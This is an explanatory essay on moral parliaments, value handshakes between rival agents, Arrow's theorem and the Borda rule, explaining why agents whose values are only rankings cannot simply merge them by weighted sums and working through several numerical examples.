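# Moral parliaments and voting rules as compromises between agents without cardinal utilities

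## Why values that are only rankings cannot be merged by a weighted sum

A moral parliament is an imagined assembly in which each moral theory a person takes seriously has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks the theory is to be true. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what they decide. Philosophers proposed this device, along with several rules from the study of elections, for people who must act without knowing which moral theory is right. The same procedures might also serve agents, such as rival AI systems, that want different things and would rather compromise than fight. They matter most for agents whose values only rank outcomes, because agents with numerical values can simply add the numbers up.

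### The value handshake

An entry on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, describes a deal to merge values by a weighted sum, called a "values handshake". Its example comes from Scott Alexander's essay *The Hour I First Believed*, in which a human-built AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips meets an AI from Andromeda that wants thumbtacks. War would use up resources that both AIs want, and it might leave the winner too weak to survive an attack by a third party. The loser might also destroy everything as it was defeated. If both AIs can work out that the paperclip AI would win with a probability of 60%, they can skip the war and rewrite themselves as one successor that pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. In Alexander's view, this is better than a treaty that gives each side half the universe, because the successor can put each resource to its best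 use without trade and face outsiders as a single power.

Dai (2008) had already described the idea more exactly in *trade or merge?*, a message to the SL4 mailing list. Two AIs build a third that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, which give each outcome a number, higher for better. They then hand over all their information and assets to it. Companies that merge keep paying to align their managers with their owners. Dai thought AIs could avoid that cost because they would only have to check the successor once, while building it.

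With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the successor maximises 0.6 × u₁ + 0.4 × u₂. If u₁ is the number of paperclips, u₂ is the number of thumbtacks, and both take the same resources to make, the successor makes only paperclips rather than a 60–40 mix. A mix appears when some resources suit one product better, or when each side values additional units less as it gets more of them.

*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) describes a case of the second kind. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, while animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if most habitats disappear. Each side has a 50% chance of controlling the future, and Tomasik scores victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so fighting has an expected value of 50 for each. But the ecologists care more about large animals and the variety of species than about the number of termites. A deal that removes 60% of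 the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, might therefore be worth 60 to each side.

Comparing 60 with 50 means comparing a certain outcome with a gamble, which requires numbers that carry more information than an order. Tomasik's own exception illustrates this with an agent that values a brain by the square of its size. The agent would refuse to split the universe's matter evenly, because half the matter gives a quarter of the full value, while an even chance of getting all the matter is worth half.

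### Rankings, scales and lotteries

An ordinal agent ranks outcomes but gives no meaning to how much better one is than another. Any numbers in the right order represent its ranking equally well, so averaging them is meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) demonstrates this with two coin-flip gambles, one between outcomes numbered 2 and 4, the other between outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Changing the top outcome's number from 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order, but it raises the second gamble's average to 5, so the second now looks better.

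A cardinal agent's preferences fix the relative sizes of these differences. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and then John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, showed how to infer the sizes from an agent's choices among lotteries. The encyclopedia's example is a traveller who likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. To place Bangkok on the scale, we find the chance of Cardiff that makes a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam as attractive to the traveller as Bangkok for certain. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. It gets 3/4 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and 4 if they are set at 1 and 5. The starting point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the traveller's choices determine everything else.

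Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such a scale exists exactly when an agent's preferences over lotteries meet four conditions:

- **Completeness:** the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A.
- **Continuity:** for any outcome that ranks between two others, some lottery over those two is exactly as good as it.
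- **Independence:** if B is at least as good as A, it stays so when the agent mixes each of them with the same chance of some third thing.

Some respectable value systems do not satisfy the axioms used to derive cardinal utilities. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give Kant's ethics as a plausible example of a merely ordinal theory. Murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but in their view it makes no sense to ask which gap is wider. They add that Kant's ethics violates at least the Continuity axiom. A strict moral code could do this by requiring someone to lie rather than run any risk of committing murder, however small. No lottery between murder and failing to help would then be exactly as bad as the lie.

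### One pair of rankings, two different winners

Suppose agent 1, with weight 0.6, ranks A above B above C, and agent 2, with weight 0.4, ranks C above B above A. Each scores its favourite at 1 and its worst outcome at 0, so only their scores for B are left to set. B is the natural compromise, because it is neither agent's favourite but both rank it second.

| Option | Agent 1's score | Agent 2's score | Weighted sum if both score B at 0.9 | Weighted sum if both score B at 0.1 |
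|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.9 or 0.1 | **0.9** | 0.1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The weighted sum picks B when B's score is 0.9 and A when it is 0.1, even though neither agent's ranking has changed. When both agents give B the same score, B wins if that score is above 0.6, but a ranking doesn't determine whether it is. If the agents have cardinal utilities, one column is right and the other is wrong, but if they have only rankings, there is no fact about which column is right.

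An ordinal agent also has trouble at an earlier stage. War is itself a lottery, here a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C. Leaving aside the damage, it is worth 0.6 to agent 1 and 0.4 to agent 2. If B scores 0.9, both agents should take it over war, and if B scores 0.1 both should refuse. An agent that ranks only certain outcomes cannot tell which situation it is in. (Even for cardinal agents the sum does not guarantee a deal. At 0.1 it picks A, which gives agent 2 nothing, and agent 2 would do better to fight.)

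All this assumed that the two agents' scores share a unit, but the lottery method doesn't provide one. If we keep B at 0.1 and double all of agent 2's scores, the new scores fit its choices equally well. But the sums become 0.6 for A, 0.14 for B and 0.8 for C, so the winner changes from A to C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two travellers can agree about every lottery even if one thinks Cardiff is wonderful and the other thinks it is only the least bad option.

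Agents may lack a scale for their own values or a common scale between them, and the second gap is easier for rivals to close. Doubling agent 2's numbers and halving its weight leaves every total unchanged, so a choice of weight can offset any difference in units. Two cardinal agents can therefore negotiate the weight, or adopt a convention such as Tomasik's 0 to 100 scale, without settling whose desires are really stronger. Ordinal agents can't do this because they have no numbers to multiply by the weights.

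### Moral theories as voters

Philosophers also encountered both gaps when studying moral uncertainty. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of Alice, who could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows all the relevant facts about what the money could do, but she is morally uncertain because she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. She has a credence, or degree of belief between 0 and 1, in each moral theory. Each theory ranks her options by choiceworthiness, which is the strength of the reasons it gives for choosing them.

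Where the theories provide comparable numbers, MacAskill and colleagues would have Alice multiply an option's choiceworthiness under each theory by her credence in that theory, add the results, and choose the option with the highest total. This is also a weighted sum, and it fails in the same two cases. Kant's ethics provides no numbers, and even two theories that each have a scale may not share a unit. For example, a theory of rights forbids killing one person to save fifty, while utilitarianism requires it, and there is no obvious way to compare how much is at stake under each theory.

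Some philosophers concluded that the project was hopeless. Derek Parfit called the problem "fatal", and John Broome suggested it was "devastating". MacAskill and colleagues reply that the right method depends on how much information the theories provide, and that a method already exists for voters who provide only rankings. They treat each theory as a voter, its ranking of options by choiceworthiness as the voter's preferences, and the decision-maker's credence in the theory as its number of votes. The rule for deciding under moral uncertainty then corresponds to a voting system.

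For rival agents, bargaining strength or the chance of winning a fight would replace credence. The analogy is weaker for them because they can lie about their rankings, a problem that doesn't arise when Alice compares theories in her own mind.

### Majorities that go round in a circle

The obvious way to use rankings is to compare options two at a time. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in these pairwise majority votes. When the voters are moral theories, each theory's vote is weighted by the credence placed in it. The Condorcet winner is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who studied majority voting in the 1780s.

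MacAskill and colleagues give the example of a judge, Julia, who is confident that a murder suspect is innocent but faces a crowd that will riot, causing several deaths, if she acquits. She can convict (A), call a retrial (B) or acquit (C). Her credence is 35% in a form of utilitarianism that ranks A>B>C, 34% in common-sense morality, which ranks B>C>A, and 31% in a theory of duties that ranks C>B>A. Weighted by her credences, the retrial beats conviction by 65 to 35 and acquittal by 69 to 31, so it is the Condorcet winner. If Julia followed only the theory she finds most likely, she would convict, even though she is certain that the retrial is at least second best.

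Often no Condorcet winner exists. In another case, a manager must choose among three job applicants and is torn between three moral views.

| Credence | View | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Virtue theory | A > B > C |
| 30% | Non-consequentialism | B > C > A |
| 40% | Consequentialism | C > A > B |

A beats B by 70 to 30, B beats C by 60 to 40, and C beats A by 70 to 30. Each view is consistent, but together they produce this cycle, so whichever applicant the manager picks, a majority of credence favours another. The result can depend on the order of the contests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) has an example with the same cycle. If the manager first chooses within the pairs A–B and B–C, and then between the two winners, A wins. If the first pairs are A–C and B–C, B wins.

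Under majority voting, two agents with unequal weights never produce a cycle, because the agent with more weight wins every contest on which they disagree. Agent 1 therefore has complete control with only 0.6 of the votes, and its first choice, A, is the Condorcet winner however much agent 2 hates it.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any procedure could do better. Arrow started from conditions that a method for turning individual rankings into a group ranking might have to meet:

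1. It works for every possible combination of rankings. (Three options allow 13 rankings, counting ties, so even two agents can present it with 169 combinations.)
2. It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group ranking.
4. Nobody is a dictator, someone whose strict preferences the group ranking must always follow.
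5. The group's order of any two options depends only on how the individuals order those two. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Arrow proved that no method meets all five conditions when there are two or more individuals and three or more options. Majority voting among three theories breaks the second, and majority voting between a stronger and a weaker agent breaks the fourth. The Borda rule, which scores an option by its position in each ranking, breaks the fifth.

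The limited information in rankings only partly explains the impossibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* reports that Amartya Sen showed it survives even when every individual has a full cardinal scale, so long as the scales share no unit. Once they share one, adding up utilities meets all five conditions. Scoring each agent's worst option 0 and its best 100 supplies a unit but violates the fifth condition, because each agent's score for B then depends on which other option is its best or worst.

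No way of counting rankings, then, can give ordinal agents everything that a sum gives agents with a common unit. They can use a method that gives up one of the conditions, and people most often propose dropping the fifth. They can also use a method outside Arrow's framework, which covers only methods that turn rankings into a single group ranking. Examples are a lottery over the options and a bargain that starts from what each side would get if the talks failed.

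## The moral parliament: delegates, bargaining and a lottery over votes

The moral parliament combines bargaining with a lottery. Nick Bostrom sketched it in a blog post, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (2009), which starts with a puzzle about two theories that both count happiness. Total utilitarianism judges an act by total happiness, and average utilitarianism judges it by happiness per person. Creating a new person who is happy, but less happy than the people who already exist, might raise the total by 5 units and lower the average by 2. Someone who gives each theory a 50% chance of being right needs an exchange rate between the two numbers, but neither theory provides one.

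Bostrom's answer was to let the theories' delegates bargain for one another's support before they vote. A small delegation can still win on the issues that matter most to it if it gives way on others. In Bostrom's example, a person with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism might donate part of their income to research on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival, and otherwise live completely selfishly.

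Bostrom described the model as a kind of metaphor and as somewhat under-determined. In a comment reproduced in the LessWrong thread *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, he added that the delegates should not blackmail each other, but he had no full definition of blackmail and no rule for setting the agenda.

### How a session works

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) specifies more of the procedure. Each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. In the simplest case, the parliament has 100 delegates, one for each percentage point of credence. A theory with a credence of 12.5% would then need 12.5 delegates, but in a parliament of eight it would get exactly one.

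The delegates vote on motions, each of which is a decision together with its list of options. Newberry and Ord leave the choice of motions to common sense, saying the parliament should meet when the moral stakes are more than trivial and the options are fairly clear. Narrow motions, such as what to eat at one dinner rather than over a lifetime, leave the delegates less to bargain with and can lead to inconsistent choices. Before voting, the delegates negotiate, and may propose new options, agree to back a compromise option, or trade votes on one motion for votes on another.

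Each delegate then casts one vote for one option. Newberry and Ord prefer proportional chances voting, under which an option with 30 of the 100 votes has a 30% chance of winning. They argue that under plurality voting, where the option with the most votes wins, a party with 51 seats gets everything it wants without having to negotiate. Under proportional chances voting, each vote raises an option's chance of winning, so even a party with 90 seats can gain by persuading the other ten delegates to vote for an option that the party finds less objectionable.

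Mathematically, this is the same as drawing one ballot at random and obeying it, which voting theorists call random dictatorship or random ballot. Newberry and Ord avoid the first name because in their version delegates bargain before the draw, so the drawn ballot may be a vote for a compromise.

A lottery can also pick an option that almost nobody voted for. To prevent this, Newberry and Ord keep a trick from Bostrom's sketch, in which the delegates bargain and vote believing that a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins. Suppose party 1 has 60 seats and party 2 has 40. Each scores its own favourite at 1, the other's favourite at 0 and a compromise option at 0.9. If each party voted for its own favourite, they would expect 0.6 and 0.4 from the lottery, so both gain by agreeing to vote for the compromise, which then wins with all 100 votes. If party 1 knew the real rule,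 it would vote for its own favourite and get 1.

Newberry and Ord say that the trick still resists the tyranny of the majority, but it does so only when the delegates can find a compromise. If the only options are the two parties' favourites, party 1 wins by 60 to 40, and party 2 never had the 40% chance it believed it had. The LessWrong thread contains a worse case, in which one theory holds that A is vastly worse than B, another holds that A is a tiny bit better, and the person finds the second theory slightly more probable. If this is the only decision to make and there are no other options, the parliament chooses A.

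The trick also works only if the delegates never find out about it. Newberry and Ord admit that members of a real parliament would notice, at least over time, but the delegates in a moral parliament are imaginary, so the person can stipulate that they never do.

### Kira's dinner

Newberry and Ord test the procedure on Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She divides her credence among four views. Human Welfare counts only human happiness. Vertebrate Welfare also counts pigs but treats clams as negligible, and Animal Welfare counts all animals. No Pork is a rule-based view that forbids eating pork but allows the other two dishes.

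| Dish | Human Welfare (40%) | Vertebrate Welfare (30%) | Animal Welfare (10%) | No Pork (20%) | Credence that it is permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 40% |
| Linguine with clams | Wrong | Permissible | Wrong | Permissible | 50% |
| Lentil curry | Wrong | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible | 30% |

Under a rule called My Favourite Theory, Kira follows the view she finds most likely. That is Human Welfare, so she orders the pork pie, although she is 60% sure this is wrong. The result also depends on how she counts theories. Newberry and Ord imagine someone who has 10% credence in egoism and 90% in utilitarianism, with the 90% split evenly among ten versions of the theory. Each version gets 9%, so egoism becomes the favourite theory, and the person may have to do something they are 90% sure is wrong.

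Under My Favourite Option, Kira chooses the dish that is most likely to be permissible, which is the linguine, at 50%. Splitting a theory into versions no longer matters, because the probabilities of versions that permit the same dish are added together. But this rule ignores how wrong a dish is. Under Human Welfare, a worse dinner gives Kira a little less pleasure, while under Animal Welfare some of her options involve killing beings that matter morally.

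Newberry and Ord expect lentil curry to win in the parliament. The 60 delegates outside Human Welfare all oppose the pork pie and have a reason to bargain against it. Animal Welfare's ten delegates have a similar reason to bargain against the linguine. Nobody strongly objects to the lentil curry, even though most delegates would rather have something else.

This last verdict is less secure than the other two, and Newberry and Ord say that the example has too little structure for a formal answer. They explain why Animal Welfare's delegates would want to talk the others out of linguine, but not what those delegates could offer in return. Lentil curry is the worst dish for Human Welfare, so its 40 delegates would do at least as well with any lottery over the menu as with lentils for certain. Vertebrate Welfare also favours linguine over lentils, because Kira would enjoy it more and the clams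 hardly count. Animal Welfare can't offer its votes on this motion either, since it already casts them for lentils.

A deal on linguine is easier to construct. Suppose No Pork's delegates, who are indifferent between linguine and lentils, initially plan to vote for lentils. The lottery then gives pork pie a 40% chance, linguine 30% and lentils 30%. If Human Welfare values pork pie at 1, linguine at x and lentils at 0, this lottery is worth 0.4 + 0.3x to it. No Pork could offer to move its 20 votes to linguine if Human Welfare moves its 40. Linguine would then have a 90% chance of winning, which is worth 0.9x to Human Welfare. It should accept the deal if x is above 2/3.

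For lentils to win, Animal Welfare would probably have to offer other delegates concessions on other motions in exchange for their votes. Small concessions might be enough, because very little human happiness depends on one dinner. But a parliament that met only once, to choose this meal, would more likely make the same choice as My Favourite Option.

### Rival methods as parliaments with other rules

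The remaining rival, Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness, is the weighted sum that MacAskill and colleagues defend. Newberry and Ord think it would probably choose lentils too, because according to No Pork and the animal views, the other dishes involve wrongs that are large compared with Kira's enjoyment. They also point out that all three rivals are parliaments of a sort, with different rules and a ban on deals.

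| Method | Equivalent parliament | What it needs from each theory |
|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | The largest party has absolute power | The options it permits |
| My Favourite Option | Delegates approve as many options as they like, and the most approved wins | The options it permits |
| Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness | Delegates honestly score every option, and the highest total wins | Scores in a unit shared with the other theories |
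| Moral parliament | Delegates bargain, then vote as if in a lottery | Enough to judge whether a deal beats the lottery |

Newberry and Ord acknowledge that this flexibility could count against their idea, since a framework that fits every method may add little of its own. Fully specifying a parliament might also require knowing how best to govern a state, and political theorists haven't agreed on that.

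Their version has a clear advantage over a weighted sum in dealing with extreme theories. Suppose a theory holds that killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a person. In a weighted sum, the enormous numbers could dominate Kira's decisions even if she gave the theory very little credence. In the parliament, the theory's number of seats depends only on her credence in it, however high the stakes are under the theory.

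### Do weighted sums miss compromises?

Newberry and Ord also argue that a weighted sum tends to pick extreme options. Suppose option A is excellent under one theory and barely conscionable under another, and B is the reverse. On a graph with choiceworthiness under each theory on its own axis, options with equal weighted sums lie on a straight line, whose slope depends on the credences and on how the two theories' units compare. The winner is the first option such a line touches as it moves in from the top right. Whatever its slope, the line will reach A or B before any option below the segment joining them. Newberry and Ord add that a compromise above that segment will win only for a narrow range of slopes.

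The range is wider when the compromise is better. Suppose A scores 1 and 0 under the two theories, B scores 0 and 1, and a compromise option C scores c under both. With weights of w and 1 − w, the three totals are w, 1 − w and c, so C wins if c is larger than both weights. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use an example in which c is 0.7, so C wins whenever the first theory's weight is between 30% and 70%. If c is 0.9, the range is wide, running from 10% to 90%.

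Options below the line do no better in Newberry and Ord's preferred parliament if its delegates maximise expected value. A lottery between A and B gives a party with a share s of the seats an expected score of s and the other party 1 − s, for a total of 1. An option below the line gives them a total of less than 1, so at least one party will prefer the lottery. Delegates would accept such an option only if they were more averse to risk than their scores imply, or if the parliament used another voting rule.

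Both parties will therefore vote for C when c is larger than both s and 1 − s, which is also the condition for C to win the weighted sum. Rescaling one theory's scores can change which option wins the sum, but it doesn't affect the parliament's vote, because each delegate compares C with the lottery on its own theory's scale.

The two methods can choose different options when one party has most of the seats. Let c be 0.7 and let party 1 have 80 of the 100 seats. The sum picks A. Party 1 would refuse to put every vote on C, since it expects 0.8 from the lottery, but the parties could agree to put 40 votes on A and 60 on C. Party 1 would value that deal at 0.82 and party 2 at 0.42, compared with 0.8 and 0.2 without a deal. But Bostrom's trick then hurts party 1. C has the most votes, so it wins outright, and party 1 gets only 0.7 from a deal it accepted because it seemed better than 0.8.

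### Why the deal has to bind

For all these deals, we assumed that delegates vote as they promised. Suppose instead that each party votes without the other seeing its ballots. The two parties have half the seats each, and both score the compromise at 0.9. Each cell below lists party 1's expected value first.

| | Party 2 votes for the compromise | Party 2 votes for its favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Party 1 votes for the compromise | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.45, 0.95 |
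| Party 1 votes for its favourite | 0.95, 0.45 | 0.5, 0.5 |

If only party 1 breaks the deal, it has a 50% chance of its favourite and a 50% chance of the compromise, which is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. If party 2 also breaks the deal, party 1 gets 0.5 by voting for its favourite and 0.45 by keeping to the deal. Party 1 therefore does better by breaking the deal in both cases, and so does party 2. They end up with 0.5 each, although they could have had 0.9. This is a prisoner's dilemma, where each side's best move leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

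A better compromise weakens the incentive to defect but doesn't remove it as long as c is below 1. A party with a share s of the seats gains s × (1 − c) by moving its votes from the compromise to its favourite, whatever the others do. If the 100 delegates act as individuals and c is 0.9, each gains by defecting, though only by 0.001.

Heitzig and Simmons (2010), in *Some chance for consensus*, proved that under mild assumptions lottery ballots always give voters an incentive to name their true favourite. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (Brandt and Lederer, 2024) recounts a 1977 theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard about random dictatorships, in which each voter has a fixed chance of deciding alone. They are the only rules that never reward lying about one's ranking and never pick an option when another is better for someone and worse for nobody. However, they fail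 to identify good compromises, because the ballot records only each voter's top choice.

So Newberry and Ord are right that their rule gives delegates a strong incentive to find compromises, but the incentive to vote for those compromises must come from something other than the rule. They let delegates make deals but don't say what happens if a delegate breaks one. When the delegates represent theories in one person's mind, that person can stipulate that no delegate breaks a deal, just as they stipulate that no delegate knows the real voting rule.

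Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) call the moral parliament underdeveloped in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, and make contracts part of their own method. In one of their cases, Jane is giving away her savings and is equally torn between total utilitarianism, which favours creating happy people, and anti-natalism, which holds that it is wrong to create anyone. If each theory's representative spends half the money as it thinks best, one half pays for fertility treatment and the other for contraception, and the effects cancel out. Both representatives think malaria nets would be better than nothing, but each prefers its own project whatever the other does, so they fund the nets only if they sign a contract.

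### Voting rules that protect a compromise

A different ballot can achieve some of what a contract does. Heitzig and Simmons have each voter fill in two ballots, one naming a proposed consensus and one naming a favourite. If every consensus ballot names the same option, it wins. Otherwise, a randomly drawn favourite ballot decides. In their example, six voters favour A, four favour B, and all ten like C almost as much as their favourite. If the fallback were majority voting, the six would block C and get A. With the lottery as the fallback, anyone who blocks C gets a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of B.

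This rule removes the 0.95 payoff that either of the two equal parties above could get by defecting alone. A party that withholds its consensus ballot now brings back the lottery for everyone and gets 0.5, so neither wants to defect alone from a deal worth 0.9. Agreement still isn't guaranteed, because if several voters name different options as the consensus, no single voter can prevent the lottery by changing their ballot. Heitzig and Simmons rule out such outcomes by assuming that groups of voters can coordinate a change of plan.

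Unanimous agreement is also fragile, since one stubborn voter can block it. Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino (2024), in *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus*, therefore designed Maximal Partial Consensus, a rule for partial agreement. Each voter rates every option from 0 to 100. A rating of 30 means that the voter counts as approving the option if fewer than 30% of voters don't approve it. One voter is then drawn at random, and the winner is the most widely approved option among those that voter approves.

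Suppose three parties have 40%, 35% and 25% of the votes, and the first two like an option Y that the third dislikes. If the first two rate Y slightly above 25, their approvals hold even without the third party's approval. Y then has a 75% chance and the third party's favourite has 25%. If the second party lowers its rating to keep its votes for its own favourite, too few voters approve Y, and the first party's votes also return to its favourite. Heitzig and colleagues proved that no party or group of parties gains by deviating if the first two like Y enough. With these numbers, they must value Y at more than 40/75, or about 0.53, on a scale where their favourites score 1 and the third party's favourite scores 0.

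In an online experiment about dividing money, a sizable fraction of participants preferred this rule to plurality voting, but those in the majority strongly preferred majority rule. A party that expects to win under plurality has little reason to accept a lottery.

### What an ordinal delegate can do

Every calculation so far gave the compromise a number. An ordinal delegate knows only that it prefers its favourite to the compromise, and the compromise to the other party's favourite. Economists use stochastic dominance to compare lotteries when they have only a ranking. One lottery dominates another if, for every option, it gives at least as high a chance of getting that option or something better. Brandt and Lederer note that this is equivalent to having at least as much expected utility under every set of numbers that fits the ranking, so an agent that has no numbers can safely choose a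 lottery over any that it dominates.

However, many pairs of lotteries are incomparable. In Brandt and Lederer's example, an agent ranks A above B above C and compares B for certain with an equal chance of all three. B for certain rules out C, but the lottery gives a chance of A, so neither dominates the other.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, an ordinal delegate therefore can't tell whether the deal is worth making, but it can tell that it would do better by breaking it. It can't judge the deal because the certain compromise gives no chance of its favourite, while the lottery without a deal gives 50%. If the other party keeps the deal, defecting gives the delegate a half chance of its favourite and a half chance of the compromise, which dominates the certain compromise. If the other party defects, the delegate again gets a dominant lottery by switching its votes from the compromise to its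 favourite.

The problem goes beyond this example. Under proportional chances voting, every party with seats has some chance of getting its favourite if the talks fail, and a guaranteed compromise removes that chance. A delegate with a strict favourite therefore can't use stochastic dominance to conclude that a guaranteed compromise beats the lottery, however good the compromise is. It can still agree to deals that don't reduce its chance of getting a top-ranked option, as No Pork's delegates can when they choose between linguine and lentils.

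Participants in the LessWrong thread reached a similar conclusion about Bostrom's egoist and utilitarian. One commenter listed six ways to live, combining a donation of 100%, 40% or 0% of income with selfless or selfish behaviour. The utilitarian ranks them from most to least generous, first by donation and then by behaviour, and the egoist ranks them in reverse. Bostrom's compromise corresponds to donating 40% and behaving selfishly. The two rankings give no reason to prefer this to donating nothing and behaving selflessly, for example by helping old ladies across the road, even though the utilitarian would care far more about the donation.

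Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid the difficulty in their own bargaining model by assuming that every theory obeys expected utility theory. They call this "a little awkward", since a person may have credence in theories that don't, but they don't know how to do without the assumption.

Ordinal delegates can compare more lotteries if we assume more about their preferences. Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong (2022), in *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences*, study agents that prefer whichever lottery is more likely to produce the better outcome. Such an agent can compare a compromise with the parliament's lottery, but it considers only which is more likely to turn out better, not how much better. A party with 60% of the seats will reject every compromise, because the lottery gives it something better 60% of the time. If three parties have a third of the seats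 each, and each prefers the compromise to the others' favourites, all of them will accept it, because the lottery would give each party something worse two thirds of the time.

*Quantile agent utility and implications to randomized social choice* (2025) proposes judging a lottery by the outcome at a chosen point in its distribution. A cautious delegate, for example, might use the best outcome that it is at least 75% sure to equal or beat. With seats divided 60 to 40, both parties would accept the compromise, since at that level of confidence the lottery guarantees neither of them anything better than its worst outcome. Neither would gain by defecting alone, because a lottery between its favourite, at 60% or 40%, and the compromise still counts only as the compromise. Delegates this cautious therefore don't face a prisoner's dilemma, but a delegate content with 25% confidence would value the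 parliament's lottery as highly as its favourite outcome and refuse to compromise. A delegate's ranking of outcomes doesn't determine the right level of confidence, so the delegate also needs an attitude to risk.

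## The Borda rule: scoring options by their rank

A delegate that has only a ranking can't judge most of the deals a moral parliament depends on. The Borda rule needs neither deals nor lotteries. Each theory or agent supplies its ranking, each position in a ranking earns a fixed number of points, and the option with the most points wins. Jean-Charles de Borda published the rule in France in 1781. MacAskill and colleagues recommend it as the default for people whose moral theories provide only rankings.

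### From positions to points

An option's Borda score under a theory is the number of options the theory ranks below it minus the number ranked above it. The option's credence-weighted Borda score is the sum of its scores under all the theories, each multiplied by the person's credence in that theory. If no theory has ties, counting only the options below produces the same order with easier arithmetic.

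Julia, the judge who believes the murder suspect is innocent but fears a riot, gets these scores:

| Option | Utilitarianism (35%) | Common-sense morality (34%) | Theory of duties (31%) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convict (A) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Call a retrial (B) | 1 | 2 | 1 | **134** |
| Acquit (C) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 96 |

The retrial's total is 35 × 1 + 34 × 2 + 31 × 1 = 134, so Julia should call one. Conviction, which her most likely theory favours, comes last.

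The subtraction matters when a theory has ties. Suppose a theory ranks one option above two others that it considers equally good. Counting only the options below each one would give scores of 2, 0 and 0, for a total of 2. A theory without ties would have scores of 2, 1 and 0, for a total of 3, so the theory with ties would lose influence for no good reason. With the subtraction, its scores are 2, −1 and −1, and every theory's scores add up to zero.

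Pairwise votes give the same totals. The retrial gets 65 votes against conviction and 69 against acquittal, for a total of 134. The Borda rule therefore adds up all the votes an option receives in its pairwise contests, while a Condorcet method first checks whether the option wins each contest. MacAskill and colleagues compare this to a tennis tournament in which one player beats everyone, but always in a final-set tiebreak. A second player loses to the first by two points and beats everyone else in straight sets. A Condorcet method makes the first player champion, while the Borda rule chooses the second. MacAskill and colleagues think each choice has some merit.

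Adding up votes produces a ranking even when majority preferences form a cycle. For the manager undecided between three job applicants, the totals are 100 for A, 90 for B and 110 for C, so he should hire C, even though 60% of his credence favours B over C.

The rule is less helpful to agents 1 and 2, who have weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and rank the options A > B > C and C > B > A respectively. A scores 1.2, B scores 1 and C scores 0.8, so agent 1 gets its favourite, as it would under majority rule. Each step down agent 1's ranking loses 0.6 points from agent 1 and gains 0.4 from agent 2, so the total falls from A to C. B can't win outright at any weights, and if the agents had equal weights, all three options would tie.

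### When a theory gains credence

An election usually has a fixed list of voters, but a person's credences can change with every new argument. MacAskill and colleagues therefore require a decision procedure to satisfy a condition they call updating consistency. If a theory and the procedure both rank A above B, the procedure must still do so after the person becomes more confident in that theory and reduces all their other credences in proportion.

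This is their main argument against Condorcet extensions, rules that elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. A simple example is the Simpson–Kramer method, which picks the option whose worst pairwise defeat is smallest. The size of a defeat is the share of credence against the option minus the share for it.

Their test case is Jane, a military commander who must take aid to a town through enemy territory. Each side has 100 soldiers. She can:

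- bomb a hospital as a distraction (A), which kills ten civilians but no soldiers
- bomb an ammunition factory (B), which kills ten engineers and leaves 90 soldiers alive on each side
- set out moderately armed without attacking first (C), which leaves 75 alive on each side
- arm her troops heavily (D), which leaves 95 of hers alive and none of the enemy's

She divides her credence among five views, and then hears new arguments for the last of them.

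| View | Ranking | Credence before, in sixteenths | Credence after, in twentieths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | A > B > C > D | 5 | 5 |
| Partialist consequentialism, which ignores enemy soldiers' deaths | D > A > B > C | 3 | 3 |
| Mild non-consequentialism | D > A > C > B | 3 | 3 |
| Moderate non-consequentialism | B > C > D > A | 4 | 4 |
| Thoroughgoing non-consequentialism | C > D > B > A | 1 | 5 |

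The next table compares how the two rules respond. The Borda totals use the whole numbers above as weights.

| Option | Worst defeat before | Worst defeat after | Borda total before | Borda total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 37.5%, to D | 50%, to D | **27** | 27 |
| B | 37.5%, to A | **10%, to A and D** | 26 | 30 |
| C | 50%, to B | 20%, to B | 19 | 31 |
| D | **25%, to C** | 40%, to C | 24 | **32** |

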